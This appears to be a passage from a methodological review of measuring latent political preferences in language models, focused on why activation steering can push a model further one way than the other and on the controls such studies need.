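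Gemma's choices followed pushes along this direction but not equally strong pushes along a random one. The pushes worked even when the model was playing a character, and could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one.

This is much stronger evidence of a preference than a party probe provides, but the researchers couldn't steer Qwen in the same way. They also found several unrelated directions that tracked preferences in Gemma, so they don't claim theirs is the only one.

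They ran one political test, using left-wing and right-wing opinions written in the first person. In Qwen, telling the model to be a Democrat or a Republican reversed which opinions scored higher on the preference direction. In Gemma, the gap between the two kinds of opinion seems to have stayed large with the Democrat prompt but almost disappeared with the Republican one. A left-wing preference that a Republican prompt can cancel but not reverse would produce roughly this pattern. But the Republican prompt may have been weaker, and with no persona, the text-only probe separated left-wing from right-wing opinions about as well as the preference direction did.

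A proper test for a political preference would start with the model's political choices, such as which of two policies it chooses to defend. Researchers would fit a direction to its choices on some topics and check whether it predicts choices on others, with no persona in the prompt. They would then steer the model along that direction to see whether its choices changed. If they found such a direction and it normally favoured one side's policies, that would be good evidence of a latent political preference, at least in the model's default character.

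### When economics lessons change other opinions

A latent preference should affect many topics at once. Fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples is one way to test whether its political views are connected like this. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on dry, academic answers to the same 200 economics questions. The answers were right-leaning for one version and left-leaning for the other.

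Both then shifted on topics that weren't in the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model scored the answers, and across ten political topics the average shift was 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left. A multiple-choice test that needed no judge showed the same pattern. Training on just 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant, moved the model 0.15 to the left. Training it to prefer country music, or pop and hip-hop, also shifted its political answers.

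The training probably didn't create these connections. When the researchers put five of the economics examples in a prompt instead of training the model on them, the original model usually moved in the same direction, though less far. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found that training on one political topic changes a model's stance on others, and they looked for the cause in individual neurons.

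Graham and colleagues think the model infers a political identity from the examples and applies it elsewhere. Some of their results suggest looser associations. The right-trained models also came to prefer turning right, stirring clockwise and the starboard side of a ship, whose only link to conservatism is the word "right". A model trained to be snobbish about classical music became more right-wing on some topics and more left-wing on the environment, so it seems to have learned a type of person more than an ideology.

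Training may also have weakened the model's tendency to avoid extreme answers. On prompts designed to draw out extreme left-wing views, the version with right-leaning economics scored 0.31 for extremity, compared with 0.11 for the original model.

These experiments are evidence that a model's political views are linked, so that changing one tends to change others. A latent left-right preference would require such links, but they could also exist without a preference, because a model that has learned which opinions people tend to hold together could follow that pattern in either direction.

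Nor do the results show that one direction is consistently easier:

| Test | Shift right | Shift left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ten political topics | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3 12B, same method | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1, opinion survey (different scale) | 0.04 | 0.02 |

When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained model still shifted clearly on all ten topics, while the right-trained model did so on only two. Training on balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so part of the rightward shift may come from academic economics in general. Measured from the model trained on balanced answers, the rightward shift would be smaller and the leftward one larger.

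## Why does a steering vector push harder one way than the other?

A steering vector can move a model further to the right than to the left even if the model has no political preference. The difference can come from how researchers built the vector, how strongly they applied it, or where the model started. Some of these causes also affect steering with prompts, but others arise only when researchers change the activations directly.

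### From contrasting examples to a vector

The usual method starts with pairs of examples that differ in the trait of interest. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which showed the trait. They ran each question through the model once with each answer letter filled in, and recorded the activations at that letter. The steering vector v is the average difference:

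v = average of (activations with the trait's answer − activations with the other answer)

For politics, the two answers could be a right-wing one and a left-wing one. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector while it processes a new prompt:

steered activations = original activations + λv

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the steering vector's push, and a negative λ reverses its direction. Tan and colleagues used seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the effect in log-odds.

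Researchers also have to choose which layer to steer. Tan and colleagues tested every layer and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), a study of political bias, favours middle layers because early ones mostly capture vocabulary and very late ones mostly affect fluency.

In early layers, a political vector may also carry more than one political idea. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between one kind of vector for economic equality, a left-wing idea, and the matching vector for state authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. A vector meant to push a model left on economics could therefore push it toward authority as well if researchers added it at an early layer.

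How the vector is built matters too. Tam found that a trained probe distinguished the parties' tweets much better than the average difference between them did.

### Why equal strengths aren't equal pushes

If the rest of the network responded in exact proportion to the added vector, reversing the vector would exactly reverse its effect on the log-odds. The model's lean would appear in its baseline answers but not in its response to steering. So when a single vector produces unequal shifts in log-odds, the network's response must be curved. The simplest curve is

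change in the log-odds of the right-wing answer = gλ + cλ²

where g is the basic effect of the vector and c is the curvature. With g = 1 and c = 0.2, the shifts are:

| Strength | Shift right | Shift left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Doubling the steering strength quadruples the difference between the two directions. The model is 1.2 times as steerable to the right as to the left at the lowest strength and 2.3 times at the highest, so a single ratio is hard to interpret without the strength at which it was measured. Bigelow and colleagues found that moderate steering changed log-odds almost linearly, which suggests that curvature matters mostly at high strengths.

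*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests one source of curvature. It describes activations as lying in regions, or basins, of unequal size. In a test with three languages, the basin for English, the model's main training language, was the largest. A push of fixed size could move a model out of a small basin but leave it inside a large one, so the study adjusts the strength of the push for each case. If political positions form similar basins, a push might move a model off one side more easily than the other even if the model prefers neither.

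Even without curvature, a model that starts off-centre can shift by more percentage points in one direction than the other. An off-centre start also made the distances unequal in the measurements Bućan and colleagues took under persona prompts.

### Answer letters and reversed effects

Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B stood for the trait, so that the vector wouldn't simply favour one letter. In some of their 40 datasets, steering still worked better when the target answer was A, and in others when it was B. With yes-or-no answers, it tended to work better when the target was "yes". Correcting for a model's usual preference for one letter doesn't solve this, because the letter affects how far steering moves the answer as well as where it starts.

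Suppose a researcher builds a left-wing vector and a right-wing one, and each shifts the log-odds toward its target answer by 1.4 when that answer is option A and by 0.6 when it is option B. If the right-wing answer is always A, the model looks more than twice as easy to push right. Asking every question with the answers in both orders gives an average shift of 1.0 for each side.

Swapping the answer labels also tests whether a vector steers the model toward a political position or toward a label. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old one. If a supposedly right-wing vector still pushes a model toward "A" after "A" becomes the left-wing answer, part of its effect comes from favoring the letter.

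Steering can also move answers away from the target. In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, it did so for almost half of the inputs. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, in which about a third of answers moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

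Averages hide these reversals. If a right-wing vector moves 90% of answers one unit toward its target and 10% one unit away, the average shift is 0.8. If a left-wing vector moves 70% one unit toward its target and 30% one unit away, the average is 0.4. The left-wing vector moves answers just as far but less reliably, yet the averages make the model seem twice as steerable to the right.

Braun and colleagues trace this unreliability to the examples used to build the vector. The vector is the average of the differences between paired activations, so steering works well when those differences point in similar directions and less reliably when they are scattered, because the average then represents few of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the thesis behind that paper, concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how a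 model represents a trait.

Braun and colleagues also found that vectors worked better when the gap between positive and negative examples was large relative to the spread within each group. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the gap alone didn't predict success across its 50 behaviours. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a large gap is little help if the examples within each group are even more widely spread.

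A vector also depends on the number and wording of the examples used to build it. With 5 to 30 examples, Braun and colleagues got very different vectors from different samples, but with 200 or more the vectors were nearly identical. Different types of prompt produced vectors with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, though these vectors worked about equally well on average. A left-wing vector and a right-wing vector built from different kinds of text may therefore not be opposites, even if both work.

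### Vectors built from one side

To build a right-wing vector, researchers can subtract the activations for left-wing text or those for neutral text from the activations for right-wing text. These choices give different results. Suppose x is what makes text right-wing rather than left-wing, and p is what makes either kind more political than neutral text. Then:

right − left = 2x

right − neutral = p + x

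left − neutral = p − x

Reversing the second vector gives −p − x, which pushes the model left but also makes it less political. The model may then give a neutral answer, which would make the leftward push look weak.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, studied one-sided steering of sentiment in Gemma 2 2B. They steered with a vector built by subtracting negative examples from positive ones, and with its reverse. The table shows how often steering strengthened the prompt's existing sentiment.

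| Push | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toward positive | 64% | 16% |
| Toward negative | 21% | 72% |

The researchers wanted to make text more emotional in general, so they saw it as a flaw that each vector favoured one side. A study of steerability needs vectors that favour one side, and the two pushes were about equally effective. Ignoring ties, the positive push moved 64% of positive prompts and 84% of negative prompts in its direction, an average of 74%. The negative push moved 72% of negative prompts and 79% of positive prompts in its direction, an average of about 76%.

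But a test with only positive prompts would have shown 64% against 79%, making the model look easier to push toward negative sentiment, and a test with only negative prompts would have shown the opposite. This is probably because each push had more room to shift the sentiment when the prompt started at the opposite end.

As an alternative, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the activation patterns associated with a concept and weakens the rest. They built each conceptor from both ends of its concept so that it would favour neither, but the sentiment conceptor still did better on positive prompts (76%) than on negative ones (48%).

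Their political test shows that a push with no intended direction can move a model to one side. On 300 questions, each with a left-wing option, a right-wing option and two neutral ones, Gemma chose the left-wing option 70% of the time and the right-wing one 22%. With the political conceptor, it chose the left-wing option 84% of the time, the right-wing one 16%, and never a neutral one. The conceptor seems to have made the model more decisive in the direction it already leaned. When the prompt described Gemma as a Republican, its choices were 50% left and 44% right, and the conceptor hardly changed the balance (54% and 46%).

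The p in a one-sided vector could have the same effect. In a left-leaning model, it would strengthen the push to the left and weaken the push to the right, which could look like resistance to right-wing views.

### When steering spoils the answers

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass test in 14 languages, then steered one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, in five. They built the steering vectors from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English and added them at 256 attention heads. In English, steering moved the answers in the intended direction with all 11 prompt wordings, and the same vectors worked in the other languages.

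But steering often left the model refusing or giving irrelevant answers. These are the average numbers of unusable answers out of 62, at a medium strength:

| Language | No steering | Conservative push | Liberal push |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

In Turkish, the liberal push made more than half the answers unusable and the conservative push almost none. In Romanian, the conservative push was the one that made answers unusable. A test in only one of these languages might suggest that the model resists one political side, but which side would depend on the language. Since the model and the vectors were the same in both, a general political preference is a poor explanation. The missing answers also distort the size of the shifts, because the liberal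 score in Turkish is based on about 29 statements and the conservative one on nearly all 62.

The starting point also varies by language. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), average political stance scores ranged from −2.5 in Portuguese to 1.4 in Thai, where zero is neutral.

Strong steering can also damage free text. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues flagged a setting when its answers were on average more than twice as long as normal, usually because the model was repeating itself. They flagged 30% of settings with a difference vector, 58% when they added the average activation itself, and 13% with the gentler version of the conceptor. If text breaks down sooner in one direction and the grader scores nonsense as neutral, that direction will look harder to steer.

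### Emotions that change policy answers

A vector that isn't political can still change a model's political answers. Emotion vectors are directions in the activations that represent emotions. Researchers identified them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in two open models.

In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues added emotion vectors to models as they answered Germany's voting-advice questionnaire. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of the parties held steady in all 84 steered conditions.

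Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias affects concrete policies rather than partisan identity. But a ranking is a coarse measure. If a model agrees with one party on 25 statements and with the next on 20, changing two answers won't reorder the parties. The leftward shift may also not be political. A more cheerful model might just agree with more statements, and testing it on reversed statements would show whether it does.

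Two other models hardly responded to steering. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers were locked on 89% of the statements and Gemma 2 9B's on 95%. Counting choices can hide an asymmetry as well as create one, because locked answers make a model look equally unsteerable in both directions even if its log-odds moved further one way.

### Equal loan decisions, unequal responses

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) report that Gemma 3 12B made balanced decisions on mortgage applications but responded unevenly to steering. They gave the model 1,500 pairs of applications, identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names.

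They then built a vector from the average difference in activations between the two groups and used it on 100 pairs. At the highest strength, pushing toward Black names in some middle layers turned nearly all of the 32 approved White-name applications into denials. Pushing approved Black-name applications toward White names changed few decisions, and neither push turned many denials into approvals.

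The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen 2.5 14B, where applications with Black names were more sensitive to steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering left less than half of the probability on the two permitted answers, so the model's decisions meant little.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the models hold hidden racial associations that affect decisions in one direction. The results fit that, but a decision flips only if the push is larger than the decision's margin, meaning its distance from the cut-off. If approvals are 1 unit of log-odds above the cut-off and denials are 3 below it, a push of 2 units flips every approval and no denials. Gemma denied more than two thirds of the applications, so unequal margins are plausible. They could explain why denials rarely flipped, but not why the two groups' approvals responded so differently, unless the approved White-name applications had much smaller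 margins. Reporting the change in log-odds would help show whether margins explain the asymmetry.

The placebo vectors, built from names within one racial group, changed far fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push. The letter A also always meant approval. At the highest multiplier, 40, the racial vector was roughly 40% of the size of the activations, above the 15% to 30% that Tam used.

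Ordinary prompts provided better evidence that the association matters. An automated search found a prompt that told the model to consider names but never mentioned race. With that prompt, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. But the search looked only for prompts that disadvantaged Black applicants, so it can't show that the opposite bias would be harder to produce.

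The same reasoning would apply to politics only in part. An applicant's name shouldn't affect a loan, so it is informative if a vector for race changes the decision. A left-right vector is meant to change left-right answers, so when it does, that shows only that the vector works. A closer parallel would be a vector built from texts that differ only in a politician's party, tested on a decision where party shouldn't matter, such as how to judge the invented senator's undeclared donation. If the model gave both parties the same verdicts without steering, but only a push toward "Republican" made it harsher, that would suggest a hidden association. It wouldn't establish that the association affects the model's answers without steering.

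### Controls for a political steering study

The most basic control is to add random vectors of the same size as the political ones. Suppose the rightward push raises the log-odds of the right-wing answer by 1.5, the leftward push lowers them by 0.7, and random vectors raise them by 0.4 on average. If this average shift and the political effect are additive, subtracting the shift leaves an effect of 1.1 in each direction, and the asymmetry disappears.

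Random vectors aren't always a sufficient control. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544 in Qwen, compared with 0.175 for a random vector, but three other meaningful vectors of the same size had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.085. A political study should therefore also include unrelated meaningful vectors, such as one for formal writing.

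Besides swapping the answer letters, researchers should report how many answers moved the wrong way and how many were unusable, separately for each push.

Researchers should build a separate vector for each side by subtracting the model's activations on the same neutral text from its activations on that side's text, using several hundred examples and more than one kind of prompt. If p is the part the two vectors share and x is the part that differs between sides, the vectors are p + x and p − x, so half their sum is p and half their difference is x. Adding p alone shows how much of each shift comes from making the model more political. Adding x and −x gives two pushes of equal size without that shared part.

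Researchers should test a range of strengths and plot the change in log-odds for each direction, stopping where the text starts to break down. If the two changes become equal in size as the strength falls, the asymmetry comes from how the network responds to large disturbances. If adding and subtracting the same vector still seem to have unequal effects at very low strengths, the most likely cause is a measurement error, because almost any smooth response is nearly linear over a small enough range. Vectors built separately for each direction can have unequal effects even at low strengths, but researchers then have to show that the left-wing and right-wing examples used to build them were equally good.
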